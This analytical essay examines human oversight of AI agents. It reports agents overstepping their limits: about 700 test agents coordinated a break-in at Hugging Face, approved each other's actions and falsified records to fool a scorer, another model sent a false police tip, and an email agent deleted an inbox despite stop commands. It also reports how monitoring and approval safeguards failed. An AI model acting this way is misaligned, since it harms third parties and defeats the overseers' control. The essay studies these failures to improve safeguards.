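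The human check had worked as Lazar described, but the thieves could bypass it because buyers trusted Ayrey's name. A similar break-in could do more damage where agents treat a message from the custodian's account as sign-off. A fail-closed rule would not help, because the intruder would answer the agents. A checksum like Gölles's would not help either, because it proves what someone approved but not who approved it. The custodian would be safer approving actions from a dedicated device and login, with a physical security key instead of codes sent to a phone number.

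### A foundation to act for the bot

In January 2025 Ayrey announced that a foundation now held Truth Terminal's wallets and intellectual property. He had also assembled a council of people he considered highly ethical to serve as its agents and advocates, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025). He called the arrangement a temporary guardianship or conservatorship.

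Coinlive reports that Ayrey's reasons were to protect the bot from interference, give it room to develop and help it with goals that still required people. He wanted it to eventually become independent and answer only to its own expectations. He also told Dodge that treating an AI with dignity was right in itself and would leave future models better stories to learn from.

Sharing control with a council should make it harder for one person to decide everything, whether out of enthusiasm or by using a stolen password. Ayrey also chose the council's members himself, whereas Collin shared control of XZ Utils with a stranger under pressure from other accounts. But it is unclear whether the council can overrule Ayrey.

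The foundation's purpose is more troubling. Unlike a guardian, who acts for the ward, a custodian also has to protect people the agent might harm. Ayrey's stated aims concern the bot's interests, not those of its readers or of people who buy tokens because of its posts. A council could pursue those aims conscientiously and still rarely refuse anything.

One of its first reported decisions shows how hard it is to separate the bot's interests from Ayrey's. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) describes how a financial committee and Ayrey discussed managing the bot's holdings without disrupting the market. They accepted an anonymous offer for part of its Fartcoin, another token inspired by its posts. CoinGape adds that the proceeds bought more GOAT, which Ayrey also owned.

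GOAT rose 16% within a day of the news. If Ayrey still had 1.25 million tokens, their value rose by about $54,000. No source suggests that the purchase was meant to enrich him, and in the same announcement he promised to donate his GOAT to the bot when practical, which would end that stake. But he set no date, and until he gives the tokens away, outsiders have to trust that he is impartial.

### Attachment

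Ayrey told Agnew that the model had persuaded him, through its humour and "stickiness", to take actions on its behalf. When he first switched it on, it talked like him, said it did not want him to delete it, and said it felt sad when he turned it off. He described the experience as "a bit close to the edge of sanity at a few points". He said the "good grounding people" around him, and techniques he was developing himself, kept him steady.

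In the same interview he warned that people wrongly come to feel these systems have souls, and compared talking to one with speaking to a mirror. He evidently felt the effect himself, even though he understood it. But his account describes only his own feelings, at a time when he was also coping with sudden fame and money, and it does not show that attachment changed any decision about a post.

### The disempowerment study

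Anthropic has much broader data on how conversations with an AI can affect people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude using Clio, a tool designed to protect users' privacy. The paper defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

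A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. The last column of the table gives invented examples of how each harm might affect a custodian.

| Potential for | What the researchers looked for | A custodian's version |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | A conversation that could lead the user to form distorted beliefs | An agent confirms that critics of the product are conspiring against it |
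| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | The custodian asks the agents whether a risk to customers is acceptable, and adopts the answer |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values | An agent writes the reply to a customer it has harmed, and the custodian sends it unread |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or under 1,500 in the whole sample. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user. The researchers treat vulnerability as an amplifying factor, which makes disempowerment more likely but is not itself disempowerment.

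Some of the patterns they found are close to a reversal of sign-off. Users called the AI "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for basic decisions and said it knew better than they did. Others asked it for romantic messages word for word, apparently sent them, and came back for the next instruction, in conversations that ran to 50 to 100 or more exchanges. There was also some evidence of harm. Some people acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed, and some regretted sending messages it had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

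Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. A model trained to predict which answers people prefer also sometimes selected the more disempowering reply, even though it was explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. A custodian's satisfaction with the agents is therefore poor evidence that the oversight is working.

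In the same feedback data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to them. Different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. The conversations people choose to rate also poorly represent conversations as a whole.

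### From ordinary users to a lone custodian

The risk was highest in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, but most custodians spend their day on code, invoices or customer messages. This evidence suggests that someone supervising coding agents faces less risk than someone like Ayrey, who talked to models about consciousness and their wish not to disappear.

A person's risk also depends on how many conversations they have. If every conversation carried the same one-in-1,000 risk, someone who had ten a day would have an even chance of a severe case within about 70 days. The real risk is certainly spread less evenly, and a few vulnerable people may account for many of the cases while most heavy users never have one. For privacy reasons, the researchers could analyse only single transcripts, so they could not follow anyone across conversations or measure whether repeated distortions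 compound, as they expect.

Evidence about long use is weaker. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Østergaard and colleagues (2025) that links extended conversations with AI to delusional beliefs and real-world harm, and anecdotal reports of people who rely on an assistant to get through the day. Such reports show that these things can happen, but not how often, or whether the AI caused a delusion or reinforced one that had already begun.

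Capture also differs from disempowerment. A custodian might understand the agents perfectly, sincerely value their success above other people's safety, and act accordingly. That person would be captured, but not disempowered as Sharma and colleagues define the term. Deference alone does not count as disempowerment either. A custodian who lets a more accurate classifier judge individual commands may be doing the job well.

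The main risk of a lone custodian is that nobody else is there to notice a gradual change. Ayrey had people around him who informally did some of that noticing. Before the agents start work, a solo founder could write down what the agents may never do and what the founder stands to gain from them. Every few months, the founder could ask a friend with no share in the business to compare recent approvals with that list. The friend would not need to understand the code to see that the founder had begun approving things the list forbids.

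## Agents that acted while nobody was watching

A friend who looks over the approvals every few months may notice a slow change in the custodian, but cannot stop what the agents do tonight. The custodian has to do that, and may be absent in any of four ways:

- asleep or away, so that requests go unanswered;
- present but unaware of what the agents are doing;
- aware, but unable to stop them in time;
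- gone for good, with no successor.

A rule about unanswered requests protects a custodian who is asleep, but not one who is at the desk and never receives a request. OpenAI was in roughly that second position in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it meant each agent to work alone, without open internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

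OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this (Fortune, 2026), but its technical report on the incident shows that staff had seen several warning signs.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Nothing that alerted the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | An alert led on-call staff to the message board and the test behind it | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
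| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal software service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face and made the connection |

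On 7 July, OpenAI approved restarting the tests, which was the decision closest to a sign-off. Staff had closed the security hole they knew about, so the decision probably looked reasonable. Two groups of staff had already seen the message board, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about it. Agents had a new board running the next day.

On 27 June, staff received the alert, traced its cause and judged that the test could continue. This part of the story favours a single custodian, because someone who had seen the board in May and June would have been more likely to ask about it in July. But one person could not have covered every night and weekend, and the 19 July alert arrived on a Sunday.

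The break-in ended without OpenAI's intervention. Many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, which led to the alert on 19 July. Willison notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

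OpenAI halted the active tests soon after the alert, but it did not report all work with that family of models shut down until 23 July, and it found one more version running on 29 July. To stop every agent, a custodian needs an up-to-date list of them.

### What people could have seen

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. AISI's alert led to action, though late, but the one on 27 June did not.

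The agents made little effort to hide from people, and they tried to falsify records mainly to fool the automated scorer. But none of them alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered it. Some thought that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anybody. A custodian could easily add a clearly marked channel for reporting problems, but these results give little reason to rely on it.

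Some agents did stop to ask permission, but they asked one another. One hesitated because the action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An instruction to wait for approval therefore can't be relied on to block unauthorised actions unless the agent's software can check who is giving the approval. Some agents later signed their messages cryptographically, which can prove who sent a message but not that the sender had any authority.

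The board received over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them all. Wijk and colleagues therefore had to hand much of their analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they could not rule this out. They did not examine OpenAI's monitoring and response, which were outside the scope of their work, so what is known about the human side comes mostly from the company itself, whose account is somewhat easier to believe because it is unflattering.

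### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, while OpenAI's agents were still uncontained, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay unacceptable.

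Anthropic judges in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. That is probably fair, since the tip was marked as spam, but a tip that looked more credible could have taken detectives away from a real case.

The test was fail-open, because the model could apparently send a form to a real organisation without anyone's approval. Unlike an outage, a form that goes through normally gives staff no reason to check. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, a blunt remedy that works even when nobody is watching.

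Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more selective, fail-closed safeguard. When a classifier detects an attempt to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. It might not have caught the false tip, because web use was part of that test.

### A stop command that did not work

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. She had connected it to her email and told it to confirm before acting. She knew what it was doing, but she wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb" (Fortune, 2026).

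The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, which shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits. The agent then kept running despite repeated commands to stop, until she ended the program on the machine that ran it.

Her instruction kept the agent fail-closed only while the instruction stayed in the agent's context. When it dropped out, the system became fail-open, though nobody had chosen that. A mail account that blocked deletions by the agent, as Grazier's server blocks merges, would not have had this weakness.

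Her stop commands had a similar weakness, because they also relied on the agent to obey. A better control acts on something outside the agent, for example by shutting down its machine or cancelling its access to the mail account. It must work from a phone on a poor connection, and the agents must not be able to change it. A custodian should test it before needing it, while an agent is doing a harmless task.

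### What eight hours of sleep costs

Suppose a custodian sleeps for eight hours, and the agents would normally take ten actions an hour that need sign-off, or 80 in all. One such action in 1,000 is dangerous. If the system is fail-closed, each lost hour of work costs $50. These figures are invented.

Fail-closed costs 8 × $50 = $400. Fail-open adds an average of 80 × 0.001 = 0.08 dangerous actions that nobody has reviewed. But a custodian who was awake would have approved some of these anyway. If *c* is the custodian's catch rate and *L* is the damage from one dangerous action, the extra damage caused by not waiting is, on average,

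0.08 × *c* × *L*

| Damage from one dangerous action | Cost of waiting | Extra damage from not waiting, if the custodian catches 90% | Extra damage from not waiting, if the custodian catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $400 | $72 | $11 |
| $20,000 | $400 | $1,440 | $218 |
| $500,000 | $400 | $36,000 | $5,440 |

If the custodian catches 90% of dangerous actions, making agents wait for approval is worthwhile when a dangerous action would do more than about $5,600 of damage. If the custodian catches only the share that Anthropic's testers caught, the threshold rises to about $37,000. Making agents wait (failing closed) therefore gains little if the custodian will approve nearly everything in the morning.

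About 12 nights in 13 would pass without a dangerous action, so this custodian could easily mistake a fail-open system for a harmless one.

The example assumes that damage doesn't grow overnight. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so an early mistake may cost far more by morning. Waiting can also cost much more than $50 an hour, for instance if an online shop crashes at midnight and an agent could have restarted it. It therefore makes sense to let agents take a short list of reversible actions overnight and hold everything else until morning.

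### Time limits and deputies

If the custodian in the example never came back, fail-open agents working around the clock would take 240 unreviewed actions a day, with a dangerous one about every four days. To prevent this, the agents' authority could expire after, say, 24 hours unless the custodian renewed it, much as some trains brake automatically if the driver stops responding.

The limit has to apply to the whole group of agents. On OpenAI's message board, one agent that had nearly used up its budget gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which then directed hundreds of others. The limit also has to cover passwords and access keys. Ending the earlier agents' runs had not cancelled the access they had obtained. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

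Unanswered alarms also need a default response. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. The 30-minute rule might have changed the decision on 27 June, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Both measures will sometimes interrupt harmless work, which is acceptable for severe alerts but would not be for minor ones. By contrast, auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, which helps only if the user is there to answer.

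OpenAI also plans clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A founder working alone could separate these powers by naming a deputy who can stop the agents but not approve anything. The deputy wouldn't need to understand the code. A thief who took over the deputy's account could cause a delay but not approve a harmful action.

If the founder and the deputy are each unreachable a third of the time, independently of each other, both are unreachable at once a ninth of the time. But two people in the same city mostly sleep at the same hours, so a deputy in a distant time zone would help more.

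### When nobody comes back

An owner can abandon agents without deciding to. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh left it running for six more days after learning of the angry reaction. An agent like that may continue until payments for the model or the computer stop, for example because a bank card expires.

An owner who has lost interest in a project can do harm by picking a successor in a hurry, as a case from ordinary software shows. In 2018 Dominic Tarr no longer wanted to maintain event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and gave control of it to a stranger who had offered by email to take over. The new maintainer soon added a component that contained code for stealing bitcoin. Tarr had no pressing reason to investigate the volunteer, since he was giving away unpaid work on something he no longer used. Custodians would probably choose more carefully if they named a successor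 while they still cared about the project.

Failing closed also leaves problems if the custodian never returns. If Grazier disappeared, his server would keep rejecting every merge his agents attempted, including security fixes, while people continued to use his software. He could prepare by leaving a named successor recovery credentials, a list of the agents and their accounts, and an instruction to stop everything before deciding what to restart.

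## Adding a second person: the Tempe crash, crew experiments and EU law

A second person could check the agents' work while the custodian is still there, as well as take over when the custodian has gone. Such checking is the obvious remedy for most of the failures described so far. Uber had two people in each of its self-driving test cars until the autumn of 2017, when it switched to one. Less than five months later, one of the cars killed a pedestrian while its only operator had a television show playing on her phone.

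### One operator instead of two

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself along one of Uber's test routes in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 miles an hour. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only soften an impact, and to leave such emergencies to the operator.

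The operator looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up with one second left. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards her phone, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash.

Investigators ruled out fatigue. The operator was nearly two and a half hours into her shift but had been driving for only about 45 minutes. The NTSB blamed automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, usually because the system so rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. A break would not have prevented her complacency, because the long run of uneventful trips was part of the cause.

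Each Uber test car had previously carried two people, one behind the wheel ready to take over and one noting unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. The company told investigators that this let it run more test cars, which is much the same argument made for a single custodian. The tablet made the notes easier to take, but the driver still had more to do than before and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

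The change also weakened supervision. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber encouraged operators to report one another, and a colleague in the passenger seat would have been most likely to see a phone and report it. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company found 18 operators breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of the Tempe operator before the crash. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

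The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The phrase "moral crumple zone" only partly fits her, because she chose to play the show. But Uber had put her in a job that people are known to do badly, and then barely checked how she did it.

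When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two operators in each car. It also lowered the maximum speed to 25 miles an hour and left the Volvo's own emergency braking switched on. A new camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. In 17 of 20 simulated variations of Herzberg's movement, the Volvo's braking alone would have avoided hitting her. Because Uber made all these changes at once, nobody can tell how much the second operator improved safety.

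Services such as Waymo's now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so their cars have to handle emergencies themselves. The Tempe operator had a harder task than a custodian whose agents wait for approval, because nothing prompted her and the car kept going unless she acted. She was more like a custodian who has switched on automatic approval and intends to watch what the agents do.

### What experiments with pairs found

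*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) tested whether crews resist automation bias better than individuals do. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Students used a simplified flight simulator, in which they followed a moving target, watched gauges and reported their position. An automated aid announced most events and recommended a response. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

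The aid helped overall in a companion experiment with 80 students. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid failed to announce six events, and students who relied on it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had an aid.

For the crew experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If two people had each resisted the wrong instructions independently, a pair would have followed only about 1.8 of them:

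6 × (3.25 / 6)² = 1.76

With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very probably have detected an improvement that large, though it could have missed a small one.

The co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to do, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so the experiment is a poor test of a full-time second reviewer. Their role better resembles that of a busy colleague whom a founder has asked to glance at the approvals.

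A pair can perform worse than expected because both people make the same mistakes, or because each makes less effort. Skitka counted errors but did not measure how often people checked the instruments. Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist in Berlin, and his colleagues measured this in a series of experiments on a simulated chemical plant. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, describes an early one from 2007 by Domeinski and colleagues. In that experiment, people who believed a colleague was monitoring the same automated process checked it significantly less often than people who believed they were working alone.

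In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) found the same with 46 people. Those who shared the task were also more likely to miss an unexpected failure. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one done alone.

In 2016 Cymek and colleagues compared the combined work of a pair with the work of one person, which these experiments had not done. An automated system made 144 diagnoses over 48 minutes, and the 36 participants could check each one against the raw data while doing two other tasks. The last row of the table was calculated, not measured.

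| Who checked | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 (78%) |
| One person who shared the task | 85 (59%) |
| Both members of a pair, counted together | 125 (87%) |
| A pair working independently, each as diligent as a person alone | 137 (95%) |

Sharing the task roughly halved the pair's potential gain. The remaining gain of 13 checks was not statistically reliable, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that human redundancy does not necessarily improve safety. With so few participants, a modest benefit remains quite possible. Most of the pairs' advantage came in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more and people sharing the task slightly less, so pairs who share a duty for months may do worse than these pairs did on average.

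The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked it but not whether they would catch a failure. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two more experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. But when participants expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs then had an advantage. This is the most useful result in the series because individual feedback is easy to give.

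The other checker can be a machine. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) studied social loafing in teams of people and robots. *The Psychologist* reports that participants who worked with a robot looked for defects less attentively than those who worked alone, although they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. The study covered a single session, and people might behave differently after months with the same machine. Still, a custodian who reviews what an automated classifier has already screened is also sharing the checking with a machine, and may rely on it without noticing.

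Hospitals provide evidence from real work, since many require two nurses to check certain medicines. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses, and the nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check, such as the dose to expect.

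Where a rule required two nurses to check each dose, double-checked doses did not reliably have fewer errors than the rest. Few doses went without a double-check, so the comparison is imprecise. Errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check without a rule, perhaps because they did so when they had a real doubt.

### The arithmetic of a shared duty

Suppose two reviewers see every request and either can refuse it. If their catch rates are *a* and *b* and they err independently, the pair's catch rate is

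1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

Suppose also that each would catch 50% of dangerous requests if working alone. The table shows what happens as sharing the duty makes each of them less careful.

| Each reviewer's catch rate once they share | Pair's catch rate |
|---|---|
| 50% (no loafing) | 75% |
| 35% | 58% |
| 29% | 50%, the same as one person working alone |
| 20% | 36% |

Loafing therefore has to be severe before it cancels the benefit by itself. More generally, if sharing multiplies each person's catch rate by *f*, a pair beats one person as long as the catch rate of someone working alone is below

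(2*f* − 1) / *f*²

For a loss of 25%, as in the 2018 experiments, *f* is 0.75 and the limit is about 89%. Two such reviewers should beat one unless one person working alone would already catch more than that. If sharing halves each person's catch rate, the limit is zero and the pair always does worse than one person alone.

Pairs in the 2018 experiments may have gained nothing because people working alone already caught nearly everything, or because the experiments were too small to show a gain. Another possible explanation is correlated error. If two reviewers each catch 50% of problems and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, together they catch 62.5%, compared with 75% if their errors were independent. If they also loaf, so that each catches only 35%, the pair catches 46%, which is less than the 50% one person would catch alone.

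If each reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands at permission prompts, the rate Anthropic measured, two independent reviewers would catch about 25%. Matching the automated classifier would take about 15 independent reviewers. A company with one inattentive reviewer should improve the review task before hiring a second person.

Two people can also divide the queue instead of both reading all of it. If each reviewer catches 50% of problems, having both read everything raises the catch rate to 75%. Dividing the queue matches that only if the shorter queue raises each person's catch rate to 75%. That is plausible for someone who misses things because of overload, and the Washington controller needed this kind of help, with someone else handling the helicopters. Dividing the queue would not help reviewers catch a harmful command that looks harmless even to a rested reader.

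### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor how it operates, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. These requirements are close to Passi and Singh's list of what an overseer needs.

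The Act also requires that the system's design and instructions enable overseers to remain aware of what it calls automation bias. Skitka tested a similar measure. Participants who learned about the two kinds of error that people make with automated aids followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. Neither telling participants that they must verify every instruction nor showing the word "Verify" beside each one made a reliable difference. Awareness therefore helps somewhat, but participants who had it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

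One overseer is enough for most high-risk systems, but not for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras against a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, for example at a passport gate. It also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption can therefore apply where people may most need a second check, since a wrong match in several of those fields can lead to detention.

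Under the Act's introductory text, the two people may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record their separate verifications. The text does not require the second person to decide before hearing the first one's answer. A court might read "separately" more strictly, but if not, two officers could satisfy the rule as the nurses satisfied theirs, with one telling the other what to expect.

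The rule does not bind anyone yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly before that date. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

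A founder whose agents write code will usually fall outside these rules. If the agents screen job applicants, Article 14 will probably apply, but one competent overseer will satisfy it.

### Diffusion of responsibility, in people and in agents

Social loafing reduces people's effort, while a related problem, diffusion of responsibility, makes them feel less obliged to act at all. In *Bystander intervention in emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students listen over an intercom to a stranger who seemed to be having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

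If real groups behaved this way and each person acted independently, adding bystanders would barely change the chance that at least one would help. That chance would be 85% with one bystander, 86% with two (1 − 0.38²) and 84% with five (1 − 0.69⁵).

Groups of AI agents have a similar problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent working alone with a team of nine on the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict, because even an ideal program that caught 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose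 how much safety to give up to save money.

Teams traded away more than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and five points or less for two other models. On another task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A custodian therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone, or from the same team's record on a different task.

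Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the agents' transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams less often tested the finished program as a whole, so they less often discovered that it would miss sick patients. When they did find the problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Each agent stayed within the module it had been given to write, as a good worker with narrow instructions might.

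The researchers then tried several ways of organising the team. The table shows how each changed the share of sepsis cases caught relative to the ordinary team, averaged over five models. The last column shows how much of the gain remains after accounting for whether agents tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain, in percentage points | Gain left after accounting for those behaviours |
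|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not reliable) | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. It was responsible for the safety of the whole program and was allowed to change any file. Most of its benefit disappears in the last column, which suggests that it worked by restoring the testing and fixing that the ordinary team neglected. The document seems to have worked by making every agent more cautious. Using both together was the most reliable arrangement on both tasks, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender.

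Adding reviewers did not reliably bring a team back to the standard of a single agent. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. They also tried all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

These results and the plant experiment both support the argument for one clearly responsible party. In the plant experiment, people working alone checked 78% of diagnoses, while people sharing the job checked 59%. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the responsible party was an agent, not a human. Their explanation was also weaker for the recommender, where testing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. Matching a single agent also doesn't make a result right, since a program that treats more patients also costs more.

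The Tempe operator was also clearly responsible. Responsibility gives someone a reason to look, but it does not keep them alert for hours when nothing happens. The safety lead, which did not get bored, could test the finished program at any time.

A custodian can easily make one of the agents the safety lead. That agent would probably find problems that fall between the agents' separate tasks. But it usually runs on the same model as the others and shares their blind spots, so it should not count as the independent second check.

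### When a second check is worth having

Two people should each decide before seeing the other's verdict, as reviewer agents should, and software can enforce this. It can also record each person's decisions separately and show both of them how many planted bad requests they caught. In the 2018 experiments, expecting such feedback was enough to restore a pair's advantage.

This kind of independence helps less when both people look at the same screen, because an ordinary file name or an approved recipient will reassure both of them. Giving the second person different information works better. If the custodian reads an agent's plan for moving a database, the second reviewer could try the move on a copy and count the records afterwards. They are then less likely to miss the same things, and neither can finish the job by trusting the other.

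The second person must also be able to stop the action. Skitka's co-pilots could only speak up, and an employee who reviews the founder's work may be able to refuse but reluctant to do so. As with the open-source maintainers, two people are worse than one if either can approve alone, because a bad action is then stopped only if both catch it. Two reviewers who each catch 50% of bad actions would together stop only 25%. Many teams work this way without intending to, because whoever is free can approve.

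A solo founder could instead exchange reviews with another solo founder who has no stake in the release. Each would have to trust the other with confidential code and sometimes wait for an answer. Two careful people also block more harmless work than one.

These drawbacks are tolerable for a few irreversible changes a week, such as deleting customer data or giving an agent new permissions. A second reviewer would be hard to justify for hundreds of routine requests a day, where another tired person helps less than a good automated check and a shorter queue.
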